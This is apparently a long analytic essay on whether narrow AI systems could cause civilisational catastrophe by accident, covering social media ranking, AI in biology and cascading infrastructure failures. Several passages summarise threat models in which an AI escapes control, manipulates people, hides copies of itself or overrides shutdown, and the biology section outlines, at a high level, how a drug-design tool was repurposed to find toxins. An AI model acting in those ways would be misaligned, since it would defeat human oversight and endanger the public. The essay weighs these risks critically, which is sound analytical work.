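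People's choices explain only part of what they see. Milli and colleagues found that the ranked tweets people were shown were angrier than tweets from accounts the same people had chosen to follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that a ranked feed also changes whom people follow, so some of what looks like free choice may be an earlier effect of the algorithm. The objection refutes the idea that machines lead a passive public astray, but it does not show that the target chosen for the algorithm is harmless.

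### Earlier alarms

New media have often frightened people. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a 1941 study in which the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Few people now worry about radio plays. This history is a good reason to distrust alarms based on anecdotes and to ask for experiments like those above.

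It is a weaker reason to dismiss experiments that have already been done. A feed also adjusts to each user within minutes, and a chatbot can answer a user's particular doubts, whereas a radio station sent every listener the same play and learned little about how each of them reacted. It is not yet known whether these differences make the effects much larger, but the feed experiments so far suggest that they do not.

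### Small averages and large populations

The most direct objection is that the effect seems far too small to endanger a society. A change of 0.027 SD would move a typical person past about 1% of the population. Supporters of the argument can reply that small effects add up across many people, over time, or through a general loss of trust.

In a large population, a small rise in average hostility can push many more people to the extreme. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve among 250 million adults, and only those more than 3 SD above the average, about 337,000 people, would consider violence. Raising everyone's hostility by 0.03 SD would add about 35,000 more. But this assumes that a feed affects the most hostile people as much as everyone else, which no experiment has shown. Stray and colleagues tested for an effect on support for partisan violence and found no significant one.

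Whether effects build up over time depends on how quickly they fade. If a feed adds e to a person's hostility each year and a fraction k of the accumulated effect survives to the next year, the total approaches:

e/(1 − k)

If e is 0.03 SD, the total approaches 0.06 SD when half of the effect survives each year (k = 0.5) and 0.3 SD when nine-tenths does (k = 0.9). If nothing faded, forty years would add 1.2 SD, slightly more than the whole rise in affective polarisation in the United States over the past four decades. None of the experiments measured k over several years, so their results are compatible with both a trivial total effect and a large one. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they measured had already levelled off within six months, which would favour the low figure.

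Other evidence also suggests that social media is not the main cause of American polarisation. Polarisation began rising decades before the platforms existed. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that it had grown fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as the elderly. Social media may still have affected those groups indirectly, through politicians and journalists who adapted to what spreads online. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people cannot detect this, because the people who write the posts have no reason to change what they write. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that changing the ranking for everyone would have a larger effect, but they could not test this.

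Sustained exposure to particular people seems to change minds. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 campaign that used paid quizzes to encourage young Americans to follow video creators matched to their interests. Following progressive-minded creators moved their policy views to the left. The experiment did not test rankings, but a ranking influences which creators people discover.

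The reply about trust is the most speculative. Over many years, feeds and chatbots might leave people without any source that most of them believe, which could make it harder for a society to recover from another disaster. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings raised trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100, so feeds can affect trust a little. No experiment has shown a feed destroying a society's trust in its common sources. When surveys record a decline, it is hard to separate the effect of feeds from that of wars, scandals or economic crises.

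Small shifts in belief would matter most where an outcome has a threshold. If each person with a disease would infect four others in a population without immunity, an outbreak dies out once more than 75% of people are immune. With 76% immune, each case leads to 0.96 new ones on average, and with 74%, to 1.04. A shift in opinion that led one person in fifty to refuse a vaccine could lower immunity by that much. But an outbreak that grows by only 4% with each round of infection would give health officials weeks to notice it and respond.

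## Biology

Biology is where a narrow AI system could most easily do harm that outlasts it, because switching off the system does not stop an organism that is already reproducing outside a laboratory. Many AI systems in biology are also narrow, since a program that proposes molecules or writes genomes may be able to do nothing else.

Biological harm could arise in three ways without anyone intending it. A tool that designs molecules or organisms might produce a hazardous one because its target does not account for the hazard. An automated laboratory that chooses its next experiments might make something dangerous while working towards a beneficial result. Or people might use a product widely in medicine or farming, or release it into ecosystems, because it does its job well, and discover its harmful effects only later.

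### A design target with something missing

A drug should act strongly on the disease and do little harm to the patient. A design tool can combine these aims in a score:

score = potency − w × toxicity

The tool avoids toxic molecules if the weight w is positive, ignores toxicity if w is zero, and searches for toxic molecules if w is negative.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, changed its software to reward toxicity in molecules instead of penalising it. The company was preparing a talk on misuse for an arms control conference in Switzerland. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules, but the company synthesised none of them.

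The exercise tested deliberate misuse, so it is only indirect evidence about harm without intent. It shows that results can depend heavily on one term in a target, but omitting that term is much less dangerous than reversing it. Suppose potency and toxicity both follow bell curves, and a tool finds a molecule whose potency is 4 standard deviations above average. If the two properties are unrelated, the molecule's expected toxicity is average. If their correlation is 0.3, its expected toxicity is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. A tool that searched equally hard for toxicity would find a molecule whose toxicity is 4 standard deviations above average.

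Leaving a hazard out of an AI system's objective matters most when the hazard tends to accompany the property people want. This can happen with drugs, because a molecule that binds tightly to one protein may also bind to others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a strong optimiser drives omitted goods to their lowest level, but this result does not automatically apply to drugs, because a molecule can be both potent and safe.

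Drug companies test a molecule in cells, animals and people before they sell it, and most candidates fail. These tests usually catch common harms but often miss rare ones. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a single case. If 100 million people then take the drug, it will harm about 10,000 of them. That would be a medical disaster, but doctors could end it if they stopped prescribing the drug, because molecules do not reproduce.

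### Genomes written by AI

Viruses reproduce, and AI can now design some of them. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covers a 2025 experiment with bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used Evo, a family of models trained on phage DNA much as a language model is trained on text. They chose phages partly because phages do not infect people.

The template phage has fewer than 6,000 pairs of DNA letters, compared with about 3 billion in the human genome. The models proposed thousands of genomes. Samuel King, a graduate student, built a procedure for picking the most promising ones, and the team made and tested nearly 300, according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026). The peer-reviewed *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, reports that the tests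 yielded 16 phages, or about one in nineteen. A few did better in laboratory tests than the natural phage.

The experiment shows that an AI system can write a complete, working genome. Much of the experiment's safety came from people, who chose a harmless kind of virus and decided which designs to build. Brian Hie, who led the work, lists greater control over the outcome among the biggest open questions. Without full control over what a genome does, designers may be unable to exclude every unwanted property. Still, this was a small virus with a well-studied template, and most of the genomes that passed the selection did not make the final list.

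### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

An autonomous laboratory connects a model that plans experiments to robots that carry them out, and the results go back to the model. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes one such project, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 planned work for robots at Ginkgo Bioworks. The project aimed to make a glowing protein more cheaply, using the protein-making machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse each set of results and propose the next experiments. After more than 36,000 tests, the cost was about 40% below a published benchmark.

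When the researchers offered GPT-5 some new ingredients, it included so many that its recipe called for a negative amount of water. Technicians noticed the error and ran the tests at a slightly larger volume. The mistake was harmless, but it is a small example of a system pursuing its target past a limit that any chemist would take for granted.

Such a mistake could become dangerous only if the laboratory worked with something that can spread. Suppose it breeds a microbe for use in factories and scores each strain only on how well it grows. The hardiest strains are selected, and some of their hardiness might help them survive outside. The model would not need to plan an escape, or even represent the world beyond its test plates. But the microbe would still have to get out, and organisms bred for rich factory conditions often do badly elsewhere.

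The best-documented autonomous laboratories could not have started an outbreak. Ginkgo's project used no living cells, and the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes materials for uses such as batteries. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the lab stops and sends a message to a graduate student, who may be asleep. Unlike stopping a payment system or a power grid, stopping the lab does little harm, because most samples can wait until morning.

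Automated laboratories can work so fast that their results are hard to check. The company Recursion has robots that can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, or nearly four a second, so its staff have to rely on software to pick out the results that matter. Software can get this wrong. A 2023 paper credited the A-Lab with producing dozens of previously unknown materials within days. Other scientists doubted that the materials were really new and that the evidence was good enough to show it, and a correction to the paper followed. If software misidentifies what a laboratory has made, it might miss a hazard for the same reason.

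People still decide what these laboratories are for. Ginkgo's founders stress that humans have to supply the right questions and constraints, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). This limit is believable because the founders sell automated laboratories and have little reason to understate what the machines can do alone.

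### Products that people release on purpose

A product can cause harm without escaping containment if people spread it themselves, as has happened with antibiotics. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, but the few that resist it survive and multiply. Doctors and farmers use antibiotics to cure people and animals, but heavy use over many years makes the drugs less effective for everyone.

Suppose there is one resistant bacterium for every million susceptible ones, and each round of widespread use doubles that ratio.

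| Rounds of use | Share of bacteria that resist the drug |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 25 | 97% |

The drug still kills about 97% of the bacteria after 15 rounds, but only about 3% after 25. At round 15, a doctor who judges the drug by her patients' recovery has little reason to worry.

AI could make antibiotic resistance worse if it is given a flawed target. If thousands of hospitals let one system choose antibiotics and scored it on how many patients recover within a week, it would recommend whichever drug works best now, because its score would not include the drug's usefulness in ten years. Doctors also overuse good drugs, but their habits vary, while copies of one system would put the same pressure on bacteria everywhere. This case is hypothetical, and a system scored over a longer period might protect the best drugs by holding them in reserve.

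AI-designed phages may also help treat infections. Stanford's researchers want to use mixtures of phages, since bacteria that resist one may not resist the others. If one bacterium in a million resists each of two phages, and the two resistances are independent, only one in a trillion resists both. If a single mutation protects against both, one in a million still does. Stanford University reports that, in the laboratory, the mixture of 16 phages quickly overcame resistance in bacteria immune to the natural phage. However, all 16 were based on the same template, so they may share some weaknesses.

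Living products could be harder to withdraw than drugs. Ginkgo is engineering microbes for better fertiliser, and the Innovative Genomics Institute in California is studying the gut microbes of cattle in the hope of a lasting cut in their methane emissions. Neither project is known to have done any harm. But if a lasting change had a harmful effect that nobody had measured, such as poorer health in the cattle, it would be hard to reverse because it was designed to last.

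I think resistance is the most plausible way for biology to go badly wrong without ill will, because it has already happened with antibiotics. It only partly supports the argument about fast narrow systems. It needs a flawed target and large scale, but it builds up over years, so people have time to react. The trouble is that they lack a measure of what they are losing or a reason to act on it.

### Hands, materials and time

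Before a design can do harm, someone has to buy the materials, assemble the DNA or the molecule, grow the organism and take it out of the laboratory. Any of these steps can fail, and an AI system that merely optimises a score will not look for another way to complete a failed step. Critics can therefore argue that a design will usually not lead to disaster unless somebody wants one and keeps fixing the steps that fail.

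Some invented numbers illustrate how much intent matters. Suppose someone has made an organism with an unrecognised hazard, which will cause an outbreak only if it passes its safety tests, leaves the laboratory and spreads. If each step has a one-in-ten chance, the chance of an accidental outbreak is one in 1,000. If a company releases the organism as a product, leaving the laboratory is certain and the chance rises to one in 100. Someone who wanted an outbreak would skip the tests and release the organism deliberately, which raises the chance to one in ten.

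*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how hard the physical work is. It reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

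AI gave no significant benefit on the trial's main measure, completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

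The participants did not have to set up their well-equipped laboratory or obtain materials, so a real beginner would face more obstacles than they did. But AI models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Like the toxic-molecule exercise, this trial is only indirect evidence about harm without intent, because it tested whether AI helps beginners do something they are trying to do, which is a question about human misuse. It supports the physical-steps objection by showing that access to information does not easily lead to results in the laboratory. But the kind of accident considered here would more probably happen among professionals, who have the skills these beginners lacked and would believe they were making a useful product.

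The need for physical steps is a strong objection to the idea that a design program could cause an outbreak by itself, because somebody must be willing to make and release the product. But that person can mean well, so the objection is weak when the harm comes from a product that people want.

### Accidents and automation

Dangerous organisms can escape from laboratories by accident. In 2007 a livestock disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected nearby farms. Staff at the site were trying to prevent that disease. But the authorities knew which disease it was, and they ended the outbreak within months by killing infected animals and restricting the movement of others.

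That reply covers the release of a dangerous organism but not its origin. At Pirbright the organism already existed, and scientists kept it for study. AI would add to the danger only if it increased the number of risky experiments or produced organisms whose risks nobody recognised. The second would be worse, because staff choose precautions based on what they think they are handling.

Growing automation is a better reply for the future, because it removes some of the need for manual laboratory work. Ginkgo now runs experiments for outside researchers from $39 each. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) presents a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory equipment around the clock and, in some cases, recover from hardware errors without help. The standard cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Anthropic shared it with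 a first group of partners in August 2026 so that they could develop safety tests before it became open to everyone.

Full automation is still too expensive and complex for most laboratories, according to R&D World's *A new roadmap for automation in synthetic biology*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said in September 2026 that using AI to automate laboratory work was in its "very early innings", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*. He expects real laboratory work to remain the final test in biology for a while.

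Automation also leaves two of the three obstacles partly in place. Someone still has to supply the materials that robots use, and automation doesn't make cells grow faster. But robots do remove the chance that a person at the bench will notice something odd, as Ginkgo's technicians did with the water. A laboratory can make up for this by requiring a person's approval before any work on an organism that could spread. This would be practical, unlike approving individual share trades, because such decisions are rare and a day's delay does little harm.

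### Faster defence

The same tools can help people prevent and treat disease. PYMNTS's *Stanford AI Agents’ Lab Finds Promising COVID-19 Drug Leads in Days* reports that a team of AI agents designed 92 molecules to block new variants of the COVID-19 virus. Two of the molecules bound strongly to variants that evade existing antibody treatments, which makes them promising leads, though they are still far from being medicines.

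Hie argues that natural pathogens are a greater danger than AI designs, because people who want to do harm can obtain and produce them more easily. This may be right about misuse, but it has little bearing on accidents, because nobody chooses how an accident happens. His other argument, that developers can build safety checks into an AI tool while evolution has none, is more relevant to accidents. However, he makes Evo 2 freely available and acknowledges that bad actors could use modified versions of it.

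Whether AI helps defence more than it increases the danger depends on which stage is slowest. Vaccine design is already fast. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators first authorised the vaccine that December, after months of trials and preparation for manufacturing. If AI had designed it instantly, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days earlier. To save months, AI would have to speed up testing and production.

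An organism can spread without a factory, but a vaccine must be manufactured and delivered dose by dose. If cases double every five days, they multiply by about 4,000 in two months. Faster detection helps more than faster vaccine design in this situation. At that rate, a health service that discovers the outbreak ten days earlier faces a quarter as many cases when it begins to respond.

Defenders would have some advantages in an accident that they would lack in an attack. Nobody would have built the organism to defeat existing treatments, and its makers could hand over their records and samples. The makers might hesitate, because admitting the accident could ruin them. Authorities could reduce the temptation to stay silent by requiring laboratories to deposit their records before releasing anything, so that the information would be available even if the makers didn't cooperate.

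### The weakest case and the gravest outcomes

Of the three domains, biology provides the weakest evidence that AI could threaten civilisation without hostile intent. Trading programs have accidentally caused market crashes, and experiments on real social media feeds have measured mostly small effects on people's attitudes. In biology, the evidence consists of a deliberate misuse test, a harmless virus, laboratories that mostly work on safe materials and a trial with beginners. Drug resistance is a serious problem, but people caused it without AI.

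The premises about speed and self-improvement also fit biology less well. A design tool can propose molecules faster than anyone can read them, but the proposals have no effect until somebody acts on them, and any self-improvement has to wait for experimental results.

Outcomes in biology could be worse than in finance or public information, because nobody can take back an organism that has spread around the world or revive the people it has killed. A small chance of such an outcome may therefore deserve more precaution than a large chance of another flash crash. Most precautions, such as independent safety tests and limited first releases, would work whether an AI system or a person designed the product.

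## From a disruption to a threat to civilisation

An accident with an AI system threatens civilisation only if the harm spreads across the world and people then fail to repair it for generations. Researchers on catastrophic risk have developed two methods that help assess whether an accident could cause such widespread and lasting harm.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, ask which critical system fails, how the failure spreads worldwide, and why people do not prevent or contain it. They call a system critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Some critical systems, such as the human body, keep people alive directly. Higher-level systems, such as food supply and health care, keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks. The failure must also spread,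 since a crop failure in one region is far from a global catastrophe. Harm can spread through natural systems, as dust does through the atmosphere, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide a catastrophe into its origin, its scaling and its endgame. Prevention can stop it at its origin, a quick response can keep it from becoming global, and resilience can keep a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction is then:

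p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. When the formula is applied to civilisation, r replaces e, where r is the chance that recovery takes generations or never comes.

Suppose c is one in ten and g and r are each one in 100. The chance of lasting harm to civilisation is then one in 100,000. If the initial catastrophe were certain (c = 1), the chance would rise only to one in 10,000. The argument's five premises all concern c and g, so even perfect evidence for them would leave r unknown.

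### A month without payments

Suppose most large banks in Europe and North America use copies of one AI system to screen payments for fraud. The system's score falls when a fraudulent payment goes through, but barely changes when it blocks a genuine one. It retrains itself every night, and one night it learns a rule that blocks most genuine payments. People whose cards fail try other cards or borrow from friends, and these unusual payments look like fraud, so the next version blocks even more.

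This accident would normally end on the first morning. Customers would complain within minutes, and the banks would restore the previous version, or switch off the screening and accept more fraud for a few days. The failure could last a month only if something else also went wrong. Perhaps the system has frozen millions of accounts, other software has acted on those decisions, and staff have to check each account by hand.

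Even then, people can trade without working banks. A labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks from May to November 1970, and people paid one another with cheques that nobody could clear until the banks reopened. The economist Antoin Murphy credited shops and pubs with keeping the cheques in use, because their owners knew their customers well enough to judge whose to accept.

Modern supermarket chains do not know their customers, many of whom carry no cash. A month without payments would therefore do more harm now, especially to people who need regular deliveries of medicine, some of whom might die. But the food, lorries and drivers would still exist, and governments could cover shops' losses, issue vouchers or ration supplies.

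| Stage | What happens in the payments failure | Where it would normally stop |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Banks share one system with a flawed target | They restore the previous version within hours |
| Critical system | Payments fail, then deliveries of food and medicine | Cash, credit and government orders keep goods moving |
| Scaling | One fault reaches every bank, and unpaid firms fail | Countries with different software keep working and send help |
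| Endgame | People lose the ability to run a complex economy | Farms, factories and skills survive, so people rebuild |

In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, the shared fault scales by leverage, because the damage grows enormously in one step. The failures of unpaid firms are a cascade, which grows through many smaller steps and so gives people more chances to interrupt it. The endgame would be a capability risk, the permanent loss of something a society needs in order to survive. They consider it uncertain how likely a collapsed civilisation is to recover. The payments failure would have to get past three earlier stopping points before recovery became a question.

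### How failures multiply

The size of a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes. Call the average number m. The first failure causes m others, each of those causes m more, and so on, so the expected total is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

If each failure causes m further failures on average, the expected total, including the first failure, is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. When m is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite value. In reality, a cascade stops when nothing is left to fail or when people intervene.

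Slack, such as spare cash, lowers m. In the payments failure, suppose each firm that fails leaves five suppliers unpaid, and a supplier fails if its cash runs out before the bank repairs its account. If repairs take R days on average, and the chance that one takes longer than d days is e^(−d/R), a supplier with d days of cash fails with that probability. Each failure then causes an average of m = 5e^(−d/R) more.

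| Days of cash each firm holds | m if repairs take 2 days on average | m if repairs take 4 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.84 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

When repairs take two days on average, two extra days of cash turn a cascade that keeps growing into one that ends after about three failures on average. Correlated failure can undo this improvement. If every bank has the same fault at once, there are too few engineers, and the average repair time might double to four days. Firms with four days of cash then have an m of 1.84 again. Correlated failure also starts the cascade in many places, and n initial failures multiply the expected total by n.

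Speed can also raise m. A manager might give a regular customer two days to pay, while software cuts off the customer's credit as soon as a payment is late. Replacing the manager with the software removes those two days of slack, which moves every firm up one row in the table.

Speed also determines how far a cascade gets before anyone responds. Suppose m is 2 until the authorities act and 0.5 afterwards. The expected total is 23 failures if they act after three rounds, and 191 if they act after six. Those three extra rounds take three weeks when firms fail because of unpaid bills, but perhaps only seconds when trading programs respond to one another's sales.

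### Tight coupling and linked networks

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why some systems have so little slack. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it argues that people should expect serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the operators did not foresee and cannot quickly understand, and tight coupling leaves them little time to work it out. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to fix a timetabling mistake before it causes further problems.

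Perrow thought such systems place contradictory demands on their operators. People on the spot need to improvise because the systems are complex, but everyone also needs to follow a rehearsed plan at once because the systems are tightly coupled. Knight Capital's staff improvised, and their attempted repair spread the fault. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make a system more complex.

Perrow's theory has critics. Air traffic control is also complex and tightly coupled, yet disasters are rare, which researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" credit to training and a habit of reporting small errors. The theory also explains why accidents happen, but not why one would bring down a civilisation. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, wrecked a reactor but released little radiation.

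Research on linked networks comes closer to describing how failure spreads between industries. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each node, such as a power station, works only while its partner in the other network works and while it remains connected to the main part of its own network. One failure can therefore pass back and forth between the networks, removing more nodes each time.

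Suppose each node has four links on average and the links are random. A network on its own falls apart only after about 75% of its nodes have failed at random. In a linked pair, both networks collapse after about 39% of the nodes in one of them have failed, and the collapse is sudden rather than gradual. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found that the collapse becomes gradual again if enough nodes can work without a partner, as a telephone exchange with its own generator can.

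The researchers' main example was the 2003 blackout in Italy, in which they thought failures of power stations and of the communications network had fed each other. Most of the country had power again within a day. Their model doesn't include repairs, so it shows how quickly linked systems can fail but not how long they stay broken. AI could still make such links more common. If the grid, the telephone network and the banks all rely on the same AI model, they share a dependency that perhaps none of their engineers has mapped. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect automation to produce larger systems with no people in the loop, which they think could lead to new kinds of cascade.

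### One blow or many

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or does damage from which humanity never recovers. On the accumulative hypothesis, a long series of less severe disruptions wears down society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

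Kasirzadeh states the decisive hypothesis for superintelligent AI, but a footnote adds that it applies equally to narrow systems with extremely dangerous and uncontrollable capabilities. This gives the narrow argument only limited support, because the footnote covers what would follow if such a system existed and gives no reason to expect one. In Kasirzadeh's decisive pathway, the AI can reach all important infrastructure and override people's attempts to control it. A system that screens payments can do neither, and it is uncontrollable only as long as people have not caught up with it.

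A scenario set in 2035 illustrates the accumulative hypothesis. Fake videos, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unstable markets weaken societies for years, and then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents makes them collapse. Some of the earlier damage is accidental, such as flash crashes triggered by trading algorithms, but the final attack is deliberate. An accident could in principle cause the final shock instead.

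The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway, is an example of two events combining in this way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that it was possible only because of an earlier terrorist attack at another airport. Diverted flights had crowded the airport where the collision happened so badly that planes could not use their separate taxiing route.

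The five premises describe a decisive event, because speed matters only when damage gets ahead of the response. Much of the evidence fits a gradual build-up of damage better. Antibiotic resistance builds up over years, and any harm from social media feeds probably does too. But damage builds up only if each disruption leaves more lasting damage than people repair before the next one. Nobody has shown that AI accidents do this, and some accidents have led to better safeguards, such as the new circuit breakers that regulators added after the Flash Crash.

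A combination of the two hypotheses is the easiest to believe. A war, a pandemic or a deep recession uses up society's slack, and a narrow system then fails fast, when society is least able to absorb it. In the payments example, firms that normally hold six days of cash might have only two left. The AI system needs no extraordinary powers in this version. Its role is also much smaller, because a storm or an ordinary software fault might have set off the same collapse, and removing the AI would leave society almost as fragile.

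### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will connect AI to critical systems so quickly or carelessly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can be fatal. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it control over something critical. Since nobody can foresee every danger, they want governments to concentrate on resilience, so that society can absorb many kinds of shocks.

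Slow adoption lowers the risk because it gives people time to find faults while the stakes are small. It offers less protection against systems already in place, such as trading algorithms and recommender systems. People may also make critical services depend on a system without meaning to, as hospitals did when they installed CrowdStrike's software to protect themselves from attack.

A long trial is also weaker evidence of safety for a system with a flawed proxy than for most machines, because the flaw may appear only when the system becomes more capable or more widespread. Regulators also do not always insist on proof. Avin and colleagues note that before the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

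The case for resilience is harder to answer because resilience directly affects the factors g and r. Spare cash, paper records and generators lower m whatever starts the cascade, so nobody has to predict how an AI system will fail. But resilience is an ongoing expense. A company that holds four extra days of cash pays for it every year but benefits only in a crisis, when much of that benefit goes to other firms. Some harms also destroy the means of recovery. Avin and colleagues consider conventional disaster response inadequate for threats that allow little time to react and no second chance.

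### Many chances to intervene

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) treats this as one version of a broader objection, that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligent AI before it could destroy humanity. They would decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy and whether to give it access to weapons. If it still became dangerous, they could try to turn it off, as Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016.

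Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints would probably fail, because a superintelligence could break into computers, manipulate people and hide copies of itself. A narrow system can do none of this. Its owners choose its target, test it, and decide what to connect it to and whether to keep an older system in reserve. The objection is therefore stronger against the argument about narrow systems than against the argument about superintelligence.

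But two of their replies still apply. One is that shutting down an AI embedded in power grids or financial networks is itself disruptive, whether the AI embedded itself there, as they imagine, or its owners did. They also doubt that people would recognise when they were about to build something dangerous, and think that competition would encourage companies to play down the risk. For example, a bank that scraps its old screening software to save money is unlikely to see this as giving up its last safeguard.

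The number of checkpoints matters less if they fail together. Knight Capital, for example, missed several in a single morning. Suppose an accident has to pass ten checkpoints, and each stops half of the accidents that reach it. If the checkpoints are independent, about one accident in 1,000 gets through. But if a shared blind spot disables all ten in one case out of 20, more than one accident in 20 gets through, about fifty times as many.

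Blind spots explain why an accident begins better than they explain how it could continue long enough to threaten civilisation. After a week without payments, everyone would know that something was wrong, and thousands of people in many countries would be looking for a way round it. The objection therefore gives little assurance that no large accident will happen, but it is a much stronger reason to doubt that one would continue until recovery was no longer possible.

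### Extinction by accident

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a study of whether an AI system could use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

They concluded that even if an AI launched all the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would make even those places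 uninhabitable. The AI would have to get these gases manufactured without being stopped.

To cause extinction, an AI would need to aim for it, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. A narrow system without hostile intent lacks that aim by definition and almost certainly lacks the last two abilities. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's similar conclusion that extinction by these routes is not plausible unless someone seeks it.

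*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* gives a further reason to doubt accidental extinction. It argues that a danger that kills everyone directly has to be present everywhere, travel wherever people travel, or come from someone trying to reach everybody, because it is too unlikely to reach everyone by luck. The paper does allow for a well-meaning attempt to reach everybody that turns out to be deadly, such as a preventive medicine given to the whole world. Doctors could avoid that disaster by treating some people much earlier than others.

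The RAND study is strong evidence against accidental extinction by the routes it examined, but it does not settle whether an accident could end civilisation. The team deliberately excluded global catastrophe and societal collapse because neither would kill everyone. A world with 800,000 survivors would still have lost its civilisation. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, such a collapse would also leave the survivors far more vulnerable to the next disaster. Because the team started with three familiar dangers, its method could not reveal an accident that nobody has thought of.

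The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, made a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), arguing that an AI could take control without killing many people and then cause extinction without hurrying. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. This may be a fair defence of the argument about power-seeking AI, but it does not support the argument about narrow AI, because a payment-screening system cannot demand a surrender or make use of one.

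### The record so far

Perhaps the simplest objection is that this has never happened. The Morris program, Knight's router, the Flash Crash, the CrowdStrike outage and OpenAI's flattering model all caused unintended harm, but people ended the immediate disruption within minutes, days or weeks. No known accident with an AI system has come near any of the thresholds for global catastrophe.

How much a record without disasters shows depends on how many accidents it covers. If one serious accident in 50 turned into a disaster, a run of 100 serious accidents without a disaster would still happen about 13% of the time. A short record can rule out a high risk of disaster, but it cannot distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in a million.

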